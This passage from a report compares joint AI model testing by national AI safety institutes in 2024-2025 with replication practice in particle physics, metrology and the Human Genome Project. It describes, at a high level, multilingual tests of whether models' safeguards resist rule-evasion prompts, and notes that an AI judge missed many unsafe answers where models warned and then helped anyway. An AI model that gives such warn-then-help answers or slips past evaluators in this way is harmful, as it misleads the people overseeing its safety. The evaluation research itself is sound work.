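| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore (languages), UK (hacking) | Japan and Australia re-ran one language each; members judged answers in languages they knew |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) | France and Korea tried variations; most members judged answers or read transcripts |

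### Two gaps in the pilot

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used two well-known public tests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer, so it also tests whether a model makes answers up.

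In the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, percent correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
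| Reading, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Prompt for the reading test | Four examples, basic instructions | No examples, basic instructions | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

To find out why, the teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, output parsing (how the software picks the final answer out of the model's text) and the token limit (how much the model can write). After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

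The maths gap was an error because all three teams wanted to measure how often the model solves the problem. Software that misreads a correct answer, or cuts the model off before it reaches one, lowers the model's score because of the tester's mistake. Singapore counted 10.1 percent of the answers as wrong in its first run and 3.8 percent in the corrected run, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test.

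The reading gap had a different cause. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two gave basic instructions, partly because the teams wanted to see how much the prompt mattered. Each score correctly describes how the model does with that prompt, so there was no bug to fix.

Which reading score to use depends on what a government wants to know. The American score is the best guide to what the model can do, since the model did perform that well. A lower score may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. If a government had promised to act on any score above 80, only the American test would have led to action, even though nobody had made a mistake. The members responded by reporting the range of scores from different prompts.

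A team that repeated the British reading test from its description would probably have scored about 73 again. Only a team that used its own prompt showed that the model could do better.

The pilot also shows that a small gap can be hard to explain. After the correction, the American maths score was still 1.6 points above the British one, more than the margins of error of about half a point on each. This may be because the British team used different worked examples.

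Singapore's mistake was fairly easy to spot. The members thought both tests were probably saturated, meaning that good models already score close to the maximum, so an expert might have questioned a score of 89.9 percent without seeing anyone else's. But when an institute writes a new hacking test, nobody knows what score to expect, and another team's result may be the only sign of a mistake.

Only the American institute ran the pilot's third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. When the members discussed this result, they noted that the Americans had given the worked examples only in English, and suggested using examples in each language next time. The other institutes learned this from a meeting without doing a second round of testing, but the discussion didn't establish how much of the gap came from the prompts.

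### Ten languages and one testing team

For the February 2025 exercise, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. The members took about 700 English prompts on subjects such as privacy, crime and attempts to get around a model's rules, and produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran them all on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and staff at the institutes then marked answers in languages they knew.

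Japan and Australia re-ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but on their own computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up changed the results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) doesn't compare these re-runs with Singapore's. The closest it comes is the Japanese team's chapter, which reports that 63.7 percent of attacks in Japanese succeeded against one of the models, meaning it resisted about 36 percent. The main report, which relies on human marking, gives a resistance rate of about 50 percent for the weaker model. The difference could come from the computing set-up or from the marking, so the re-runs don't show whether the set-up changed the results.

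The human marking was more informative. In six of the ten languages, people disagreed with the AI judge on more than 5 percent of answers, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15 percent). The Japanese team broke down its results for 400 answers from each model:

| | Unacceptable answers, according to people | Of these, caught by the AI judge | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
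| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

The judge raised no false alarms, but it missed about half of Model 1's bad answers and nearly two-thirds of Model 2's. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that Model 1 answered acceptably 90 percent of the time in Japanese, whereas the human markers put the figure at 80 percent. Across the languages, the judge's errors were most common when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway, because the judge tended to accept the warning.

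The human markers weren't fully reliable either. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second look. The Japanese markers could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, and their team recommended hiding both in future. On a question about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, the models' English and French answers were similar, but the French marker thought the answer gave usable instructions and the English marker didn't.

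The institutes had in effect specialized by language. The AI judge and the human markers served as checks on each other, but few languages had a second team of native speakers to check the first. In Telugu, one person did all the marking.

The UK ran the hacking part of the exercise, with 800 attempts on a public test called Cybench and 130,000 on a test that France had built. This time the members agreed on the prompts and the software before they started. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that this saved time they would otherwise have spent reconciling results and logs. In the pilot, though, they found Singapore's mistake by doing that work. Teams that share a set-up from the start will disagree less, even if the set-up is wrong.

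### A shared baseline for AI agents

The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents that use tools such as a command line. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participating members. The United States did not take part, although the hacking tests used software that its institute had written.

Singapore again ran the main tests for fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two models behaved safely in 46 percent and 23 percent of cases on average. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges disagreed with the human markers in about 23 and 28 percent of cases. Based on what they learned in February, the members now kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet. Australia, Japan and Korea also checked Singapore's marking of the English answers.

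France and Korea varied Singapore's design. The French team noticed that the AI judge was instructed to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, so it wrote simpler instructions and tried them on a different model. The Korean team changed the temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one exception that it couldn't explain. It suspected that the AI judge might have mislabelled some of the answers.

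Three members ran the hacking tests: the UK, Australia and the EU, whose part is described in the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested two models on Cybench's 40 professional-level puzzles and on 79 mostly easier ones from Intercode. In each puzzle, the agent has to find hidden text by breaking into or decoding something. All three institutes started from the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and the same temperature and token limit, and then each changed different settings.

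| What the institutes changed | Effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect, but the agents used many more tokens |
| Doubling the token limit to 5 million | Almost none |
| More attempts per task | Results became more certain up to about five attempts, then levelled off |
| Higher temperature | One model did worse, the other was barely affected |
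| Different set of puzzles | By far the largest effect |

The stronger model solved about 68 percent of the Intercode puzzles but only about 10 percent of the Cybench puzzles, partly because the Cybench puzzles are designed to be harder. If one institute used Intercode and another used Cybench, their reported "hacking success rates" could differ by nearly 60 points without either making a mistake. For a second institute, choosing its own tasks is likely to matter more than adjusting the settings on another institute's tasks.

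Prompts mattered much less here than in the pilot's reading test, where the highest and lowest scores were more than nine points apart. An institute therefore can't assume that the effect it found on one test will hold for another. Prompts could still be important in hacking tests, because the three institutes tried only two alternative prompts on two models.

Chance also had a large effect on the results. On Intercode, one model solved 39 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 45. Two institutes that gave the same model one attempt at each puzzle could easily record different puzzles as solved, even with the same software. An institute that repeats another's test therefore needs to run each task several times before treating a difference as a sign of error.

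The published hacking results are broken down by model, test and setting, but not by institute, so readers can't see whether the UK, Australia and the EU got the same baseline scores. A comparison would have shown how much results vary when different governments run the same test in the same way.

### Mistakes that matching scores would miss

The institutes learned more about the hacking tests by reading transcripts of the agents' work. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of the stronger model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the weaker model's. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed every time.

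A keyword search is a rough measure, and Seah and colleagues point out that a better model could often have found a way round the faults. But the faults came with the shared tasks and test environment, so they could have lowered every institute's scores, and comparing the scores wouldn't have revealed this. The members found the faults because they divided up the transcripts and looked for different problems, such as agents giving up, repeating themselves or making things up.

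The final report's summary of key findings swaps the results for two models. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at higher temperatures. Its average score on Intercode fell by 39 percent between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F was much less affected. The summary instead reports that F got worse and E was largely unaffected, and UK AISI's web page repeats the mistake. The practical advice, to tune the temperature for each model, is the same either way. But nine members took part in the exercise and the mistake still got through, which suggests that having many contributors is a poor substitute for assigning one person to check the summary against the results.

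### Who was able to repeat a test?

Only Singapore and the UK ran models in all three exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the published reports to record each institute's role. Australia ran models in two, and the US, Japan, France, Korea and the EU in one each. The paper found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Its count may miss some work, since the reports could describe the leading institutes' contributions more fully than the others'.

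Kenya's experience shows that contributing to a test is different from being able to repeat it. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July 2025 exercise, and its staff translated and marked answers in Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking rules. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team was well placed to notice the problem in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that caused it.

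A member in Kenya's position can check the marking and point out unrealistic tasks, which is useful redundancy. But it can't take over if Singapore stops testing, or find out whether a fault in Singapore's set-up affected the scores. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. More members could then repeat a test, though each exercise would take more work to coordinate.

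### How close the exercises came to independent checks

An independent check works best if each team settles its method and records its result before seeing anyone else's. The pilot came closest to this, because three teams produced separate first scores, but their experts met every week during testing and so could influence one another. The teams discussed registering their methods in advance for future tests. Blind testing of AI models is still new. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that used cryptographically secure environments.

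The teams in the pilot also had reason to look for mistakes only where their scores differed. If the American and British software had misread the same answers in the same way, Singapore's bug might have gone unnoticed. The exercises therefore show that a second team can catch errors, but not how often two teams make the same one. One clear scoring error among the three first runs of the maths test is also too little data for a reliable error rate.

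The tests were easier than those that governments care about most. Most of the benchmarks were public, so the models may have seen the questions in training. Several of the models were free to download, so the institutes did not have to negotiate access to them with a company. The members said in February 2025 that the results were not a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They said much the same in July, when they were mainly interested in how to test agents. Institutes might be less willing to share code and logs with one another if a company's release or an ally's reputation depended on the results.

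The pilot's methods would also be difficult to fit into the few weeks an institute may have with an unreleased model, unless the teams had prepared their tests and agreed how to share logs well before they received the model. The pilot took much of October and November 2024 to run three standard tests on a model that was already public.

### Joint work by the US and UK, and after July 2025

The American and British institutes also worked together outside these exercises. In their April 2024 agreement, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes, they planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. By that November, AISI reported several joint testing exercises with the US government. In late 2024 the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, each institute largely using its own tasks.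 Tests like these are closer to what governments need than the Network's exercises, because they involve unreleased models and real dangers. But scores from different tasks are hard to compare, so a gap between the two institutes' results wouldn't by itself have indicated an error.

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026. Since July 2025 the Network's public joint work has been on written guidance, and its members have published no new scores that would show whether the guidance makes their results agree. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so the error rates and setting effects measured in 2025 may no longer hold. The members could update these figures cheaply by having several institutes run the same baseline separately and publish their scores.

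## Where has international science gained by doing the same work twice?

AI institutes have tested the same models together only three times, but physicists and measurement laboratories have repeated one another's work for decades. Some large international projects divided the work among countries instead. Three well-documented cases of overlap are a pair of giant detectors at CERN near Geneva, the checks on a 2011 report that neutrinos travel faster than light, and the comparisons that national measurement institutes run with each other.

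### Two detectors on one collider

Two general-purpose detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), ATLAS and CMS, record the debris from proton collisions at different points on the ring. A separate collaboration of more than 3,000 physicists runs each one. CERN calls it vital to have two independently designed detectors, so that one team can confirm the other's discoveries.

*Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider* (Grannis and Montgomery, 2023) reports that nearly every collider since about 1980 has had at least two general-purpose detectors. Earlier detectors were cheap compared with the accelerator, so building several was easy. Later ones cost far more, but physicists still wanted a second for competition and verification. The second team needs its own detector and staff but shares the collider.

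The ATLAS and CMS detectors use different technologies. Their designers expected about 20 collisions every 25 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), which no detector had coped with before, and relied heavily on simulations. ATLAS measures the energy of photons (particles of light) with liquid argon. CMS uses lead tungstate crystals and tracks particles entirely with silicon sensors, which nobody had done before. Junk and Lyons (2020) explain in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* that physicists get more for their money from two different technologies than from an exact duplicate, because each has different strengths and weaknesses.

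A second detector can still be unaffordable. The United States is building an Electron Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and its planners expect to have barely enough money for one detector. An expert panel favoured a second, but the planners have put off approving it. Grannis and Montgomery wrote their paper to argue for a second detector. Both worked on the second detector at the Tevatron, an earlier American collider, so they are not neutral, but they report cases in which their own team was wrong.

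### What the second team caught

Physicists measure the strength of a signal in standard deviations, or sigma. The higher the number, the less likely chance alone would produce the signal. The probability is about 1 in 740 at 3 sigma and about 1 in 3.5 million at 5 sigma, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. Physicists give a particle's mass in GeV, and a proton's is about 1 GeV.

The Tevatron's two teams, CDF and DØ, checked each other's surprising results for years:

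| Claim by one team | What happened next |
|---|---|
| CDF: signs of a new particle at 144 GeV, just over 3 sigma | DØ followed the same procedure with its own data and found nothing |
| CDF: 12 percent of muons (heavy relatives of the electron) in a sample started unexpectedly far from the collision | DØ found 0.4 percent, consistent with none |
| DØ: a particle called the Ωb has a mass of 6.165 GeV | CDF measured 6.054 GeV, and a third team at CERN later agreed with CDF |
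| DØ: a new particle made of four quarks, 6.7 sigma | CDF and three teams at CERN didn't see it; physicists still disagree about why |
| DØ: an unexpected imbalance between matter and antimatter, 3.9 sigma | CDF couldn't check it |

DØ never found the mistake in its Ωb measurement, but it conceded that people should disregard the result. A second team can therefore show that a result is wrong even if nobody finds out why.

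CDF couldn't check the last claim because its equipment, unlike DØ's, didn't allow it to reverse its magnets to cancel out false imbalances. An AI institute without biologists would likewise be unable to check a larger institute's report that a model could help someone make a bioweapon.

The two teams also gained from working in parallel when neither was wrong. DØ published an early limit on how fast one type of particle switches between matter and antimatter, and CDF soon followed with a more precise measurement. Grannis and Montgomery think the competition made CDF publish sooner. Later the teams combined their data and confirmed a process that produces top quarks, which neither could have done alone.

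### How two teams found the Higgs boson

ATLAS and CMS keep their unfinished results secret from each other, and each collaboration has its own statistics committee. Junk and Lyons explain that a joint committee would break confidentiality, and that physicists worry a rival might give them overly cautious advice to make their results look weaker.

The teams also try to avoid biasing their own results. In the search for the Higgs boson, then the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory, ATLAS settled its two most precise analyses before looking at the 2012 data. In a third analysis, it hid the data in the range where the Higgs might appear until its predictions matched the data elsewhere. These steps kept anyone from adjusting the rules for selecting data to make a signal look bigger.

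Both teams announced the new particle in July 2012. ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma at 126.0 GeV in *Observation of a New Particle* (2012), and CMS reported 5.0 sigma at 125.3 GeV in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). The margin of error on each mass was about 0.6 GeV, so chance could explain the gap between them.

The ATLAS and CMS results each passed the threshold for a discovery. But that threshold only guards against chance, and a badly calibrated instrument can produce a strong false signal however much data a team collects. The second result helped because a fault in ATLAS's liquid argon would have been unlikely to coincide with a false signal at the same mass in CMS's crystals.

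### A signal that both teams saw and both lost

In December 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams both reported more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV, which could have come from a new particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs. ATLAS gave the details in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s = 13 TeV* (2016), and *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) gives the figures for CMS.

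| | ATLAS | CMS | Real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 2011 data | 2.9 sigma | 3.1 sigma | Yes |
| Higgs, July 2012 | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma | Yes |
| 750 GeV, local | 3.9 sigma | 3.4 sigma | No |
| 750 GeV, global | 2.1 sigma | 1.6 sigma | No |

The local figure is the strength of the signal at that one mass. The global figure allows for the team having searched many masses, any of which could have shown a bump by chance. For ATLAS, this adjustment raised the probability of chance producing such a signal from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 56.

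CMS called its result a "modest excess" in *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016) and said it needed more data. But *First interpretation of the 750 GeV di-photon resonance at the LHC* (2015), a theory paper, had combined the two signals and called them "strong evidence for new physics". Fowlie (2021) reports in *Comment on "Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results"* that theorists and others wrote about 500 papers on the supposed particle.

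The signal disappeared about six months later. ATLAS collected nearly four times as much data in 2016 as in 2015 and found no significant excess in the new data, as it reported in *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016). CMS found no significant excess in its new data either.

The LHC teams run so many searches that some of their bumps will line up by chance, and Fowlie says that signals like the one at 750 GeV attract a lot of interest and then vanish about once a year. The theorists still had a reason to take this one seriously. Once ATLAS had a bump there, CMS was no longer searching everywhere, so a bump in the same place seemed unlikely to be luck. Using different equipment and separate analyses protects against a shared fault, but guarding against chance takes more data.

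The Higgs signals in the 2011 data were no stronger, yet they were real. One difference is that the standard theory predicted a Higgs boson, and earlier searches had ruled out most of its possible masses. The 2011 signals were in one of the few gaps left. The standard theory predicted no particle at 750 GeV. As in the earlier example of two institutes testing a model for a dangerous ability, the same evidence justifies more confidence when the starting probability is higher. Two weak signs that a model can plan a cyberattack should be more convincing if its predecessor nearly could.

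A result with more confirmations can also be wrong. In 2003 four experiments reported a particle made of five quarks, each at 4 to 5 sigma, and six more reported evidence for it over the next two years. Many other teams, often with far more data, found nothing, and physicists concluded that it doesn't exist. Junk and Lyons suggest that the positive teams had estimated the background badly, chosen their data after seeing the results, and been unlucky. One of the original teams repeated its experiment at the same energy with much more data and didn't find the particle again.

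### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. CERN sent them 730 kilometres through the ground to OPERA's detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, and they seemed to arrive about 58 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The result contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. The team had spent months looking for a mistake, and it asked other physicists to examine the result and measure the speed independently.

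| Measurement | Neutrinos | How far ahead of light |
|---|---|---|
| OPERA, September 2011 | Over 15,000 | 57.8 nanoseconds |
| OPERA repeat, November 2011 | About 20 | Still early |
| ICARUS, March 2012 | 7 | 0.3 nanoseconds |
| OPERA, corrected | 15,223 | 6.5 nanoseconds |
| ICARUS repeat, May 2012 | 25 | 0.1 nanoseconds |

The first ICARUS result and the corrected OPERA result each had a margin of error of about 10 nanoseconds, so both were consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reported the second ICARUS measurement, which was about four times as precise.

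OPERA's first repeat used much shorter pulses of neutrinos. This ruled out an error in working out when the neutrinos had left CERN, according to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*. But OPERA still timed their arrival with the same equipment, so the repeat contained the original mistake.

The team found the fault when it rechecked its timing system that winter. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a time signal to the underground detector through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. The fibre was not properly connected, so less light got through and the electronics took longer to register each pulse. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports that this added about 73 nanoseconds to the delay. This made OPERA's clock run late, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The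 team also found that another part of the clock ran slightly fast, which had hidden some of the error.

Another detector at Gran Sasso, LVD, showed when the fault began. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes pass through OPERA and then through LVD, 160 metres away, so physicists could use them to compare the detectors' clocks. The time difference jumped in about August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the fibre. The fault had affected all the neutrino data. If the two teams had compared their clocks routinely, they might have noticed the fault years before the announcement.

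### What ICARUS added

ICARUS was a third detector at Gran Sasso and used the same beam. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) report that the two teams shared CERN's record of when the protons that produced the neutrinos left, a precise GPS link between the two laboratories, and the survey for most of the distance. But ICARUS was a different kind of detector, with its own electronics and its own calibration of the fibre that carried the time signal underground.

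OPERA had reported the suspect fibre three weeks before ICARUS published, so ICARUS didn't discover the fault. It did show, without relying on OPERA's explanation, that the neutrinos weren't travelling faster than light. Its result also suggested that the parts of the measurement the two experiments shared had no large error, because such an error would have shifted ICARUS's result too. If the shared GPS link had been wrong by 60 nanoseconds, both teams would probably have found neutrinos travelling faster than light, and ICARUS would have seemed to confirm OPERA's result.

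Seven neutrinos were enough to check OPERA's result because its problem was not a shortage of data. The check was also fairly cheap. ICARUS already existed for other research, and its team added some recording equipment and recalibrated its fibre. CERN supplied about two weeks of special pulses, which OPERA also used. In June 2012, four teams at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, reported neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

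OPERA's result got so much attention because almost nobody believed it. An AI institute's report that a model is harmless would seldom surprise anyone, so a fault in its test, like OPERA's loose cable, could go unnoticed for much longer.

### One weight, many laboratories

National measurement institutes keep their countries' standards for quantities such as mass, length and time. They have to show that a kilogram in Tokyo is the same as a kilogram in Paris. Since 1999 they have done this under the International Committee for Weights and Measures' Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA). OECD's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA* counts 102 signatory institutes and more than 1,700 comparisons.

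The most important of these are called key comparisons. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) sets out the rules in *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021). A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the main techniques in a field and appoints one institute as the pilot. In the simplest version, the pilot sends a single object, such as a weight, from one laboratory to the next, often carried by hand.

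Each laboratory measures the object with its usual method, because the aim is to compare those methods. It sends the pilot its result and a detailed estimate of its uncertainty. The pilot combines the results into a reference value, which serves as the best estimate of the true value, and calculates how far each laboratory's result is from it. In exceptional cases, the specialists decide that no reference value makes sense and compare the laboratories' results in pairs instead.

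Suppose the reference value for a weight is 20 micrograms above a kilogram, and a laboratory reports 60. If the uncertainty in that 40-microgram difference is 50 micrograms, the laboratory agrees with the others, but if it is 30, something is probably wrong. A laboratory could pass more easily by claiming a large uncertainty, but then its customers would get less precise calibrations.

### When a laboratory disagrees

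If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic but doesn't say how large the difference is or in which direction, so the laboratory can't adjust its answer towards everyone else's. If the laboratory finds no numerical error, the result stands and goes into the report under its name. The laboratory can withdraw a result only for a reason outside its control, such as damage to the object.

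A laboratory that thinks its result was unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, but the new comparison doesn't erase the first. If the result conflicts with the precision the laboratory advertises, its regional measurement organisation has 90 days to produce a plan to fix the problem. If the problem remains six months after it was discovered, the organisation has the affected services greyed out in the public database.

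In the AI institutes' 2024 pilot, Singapore's team knew the other teams' scores when it corrected its own. That was fine for finding bugs, but it would be a poor way to test whether the institutes can trust one another.

### How a comparison turns into trust

Each measurement institute publishes a list of the calibrations it offers and their precision. It must support the list with comparison results and a quality system, and other institutes review it. The countries in the arrangement then recognise one another's certificates for those services, so a factory can have its instruments calibrated at home and use the certificate abroad. *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, from AIST, the Japanese research agency that includes the country's measurement institute, says this recognition gives governments a technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation.

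One comparison can support several related services, so the institutes don't have to compare everything. The plan for each comparison has to specify which services it supports, which BIPM calls "how far the light shines". Regional groups also run their own comparisons and link them to the worldwide one through laboratories that take part in both, so not every laboratory has to join each worldwide comparison. This modest amount of repeated work lets countries rely on each other for the rest.

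Of the three cases, key comparisons are the closest to what AI institutes would need if they wanted to specialize. But the measurement institutes agree on exactly what they are measuring and let each institute choose its method, whereas the AI institutes left the question open in their 2024 reading test and shared a baseline method in their 2025 hacking tests. A similar arrangement for AI would need a precise question first, and then separate methods for answering it.

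Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. Each measurement institute pays for its own measurements, and the pilot normally pays for the object and for organising the comparison. The object can spend up to 18 months travelling, and the committee normally expects results in about three years. An AI company could release several new models in that time. Software is quicker to send than a weight, but the model has to stay the same throughout the comparison, and companies often update their models.

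Measurement institutes also run pilot studies to work out how to measure something new or to train staff. These studies normally don't count as evidence that a laboratory can do the measurement reliably. The AI institutes' joint exercises have been closer to pilot studies than to key comparisons, because participants used them to improve their methods.

Two members of the Network can easily consult experts in this work. The American centre is part of NIST, the US national measurement institute, and the French measurement and testing laboratory LNE is a partner in INESIA. Experts at NIST and LNE could help design a comparison, although AI models, unlike the objects they usually measure, can change their behaviour when tested.

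## Where has international science divided the work, and with what results?

Two detector teams at CERN search for the same particles so that each can check the other's results. The biologists who sequenced the human genome instead gave most stretches of DNA to one laboratory each. Governments have also divided the work of building the ITER fusion reactor, testing chemicals for safety and tracking flu viruses. The genome project finished two years ahead of its original target, but ITER's builders abandoned their schedule.

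### One region, one centre

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical bases in human DNA. Laboratories in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Japan and China took part. According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing.

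In the early 1990s, teams mapping the human genome often worked on overlapping sections with different methods, and rival researchers searching for genes kept data from one another. When leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda in February 1996, 99 percent of the genome still needed sequencing. Their main worries were coordination, competition and duplication, so they set up a website where each centre announced which regions it planned to sequence. A Japanese team drew criticism for starting on chromosome 21 without declaring it.

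A centre could still claim a region and then make little progress on it, so in 1997 the leaders limited claims. Under the rules on the Human Genome Project's website, a claim covered at least a million bases and lasted at most a year. A centre's claims could total at most about three times the sequence it had released the year before. At the yearly meetings, the centres also compared what they had promised with what they had delivered.

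The division became stricter as the work sped up. After the project's fourth strategy meeting, NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, reported that the centres had divided the whole genome among themselves, each taking its own region. They also agreed to review progress every quarter and reassign regions if a centre fell behind. In the last phase, each chromosome had a responsible centre. UCSC's *Human Genome Working Draft Chromosome Reports* lists eight of the 24 under the Sanger Centre in England, four each under centres in St. Louis and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one or two each under six others.

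### Releasing data every day

At the 1996 meeting, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had led the sequencing of a small worm's genome, proposed that large centres release new human sequence automatically, preferably every day. Scientists normally shared such data only when they published a paper. This let every centre see what the others had done, so nobody needed to repeat it, and outsiders could spot mistakes early. Daily release also made it harder to patent raw sequence.

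Some leading scientists objected to daily release. The geneticist Maynard Olson said that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. One delegate said people were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis". Sulston proposed treating the daily data as a rough early version that people could use or ignore, and releasing the finished sequence separately. Few centres managed daily release, and in 1997 some released data only every three months.

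The funders pressured countries that held data back. Germany's research ministry planned to let a group of drug companies see its data up to three months before everyone else. The other countries warned that this could lead to duplicate sequencing, since a centre can't rely on a partner's results if it can't see them. In March 1997 American officials told the ministry that if it kept the restrictions, Germany would not in fact be participating in the project. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the restrictions. In March 1998 the American and British funders wrote to Ken-ichi Matsubara, an Osaka University biologist who helped lead Japan's genome programme, with a similar message.

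### Checking samples

Most regions of the genome were sequenced by only one centre, so the project needed another way to find errors. According to the Wellcome Trust's *Summary of the Report of the Second International Strategy Meeting* (1997), the centres agreed that year that most finished sequence should have no more than one error in 10,000 bases. They also agreed to swap raw data and to send each set to two other centres, in the hope that the two would compete to find errors. In an early exchange among American centres, the two checkers reached the same broad verdict on 28 of 37 samples but often found different errors in them.

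The largest check came at the end of the project, when NHGRI asked a team at Stanford, which had itself sequenced chromosome 19, to test the work of seven other centres. *Quality assessment of the human genome sequence*, by Schmutz, Wheeler and colleagues, describes how the team resequenced the DNA in 197 samples, about 1 percent of the genome, instead of only rereading the centres' files. All seven centres met the standard, with about one wrong base in 54,000 overall. But the best centre made one error in about 154,000 bases and the worst one in about 25,000. Twelve samples also contained a larger mistake, with at least 50 wrong bases in a row.

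Two of the biggest producers, which had together sequenced 39 percent of the genome, checked 38 of each other's samples by reanalysing the existing data and found only about one error in 651,000 bases. Schmutz and colleagues warn against comparing this rate with the one from fresh sequencing, because reanalysis can't detect all the errors that fresh sequencing finds. Similarly, an AI institute that rereads a partner's logs can find scoring mistakes but can't discover what the model would have done with a better prompt.

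Before the Stanford study, other laboratories had independently verified fewer than 5 million of the 2.8 billion finished bases. To check accuracy, the centres had relied mostly on software that estimated its own error rate and on comparing neighbouring pieces of sequence where they overlapped. Schmutz and colleagues recommended that future projects sample finished work continuously, so that centres could learn from their mistakes in time to fix them.

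### What Celera changed

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. Celera skipped the slow mapping stage. It planned to sequence fragments from the whole genome and have computers fit them together, a method the project had rejected because it might leave gaps.

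The public project's leaders responded quickly. They concentrated the work in five large centres, replaced many meetings with phone calls, often weekly, and bought the same new machines as Celera. They also moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. The draft, published in 2001, covered about 94 percent of the genome. *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004) reports that the final version had 2.85 billion bases and only 341 gaps.

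The rivalry also led Congress to ask whether the public project was redundant. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, replied that a company's managers could change their plans and stop releasing data, so someone else had to be ready to finish the job. Both projects went ahead, but they weren't independent checks on each other, because Celera used the public data. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite a later study by the economist Heidi Williams, who found that genes the public project had released first received 20 to 30 percent more scientific citations than genes under Celera's restrictions.

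### A reactor in pieces

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US. According to ITER, they supply 90 percent of their contributions as components and buildings and 10 percent as cash. Several members often make the same kind of part to gain the industrial experience they will need if they want to build demonstration reactors at home, not to check each other's work.

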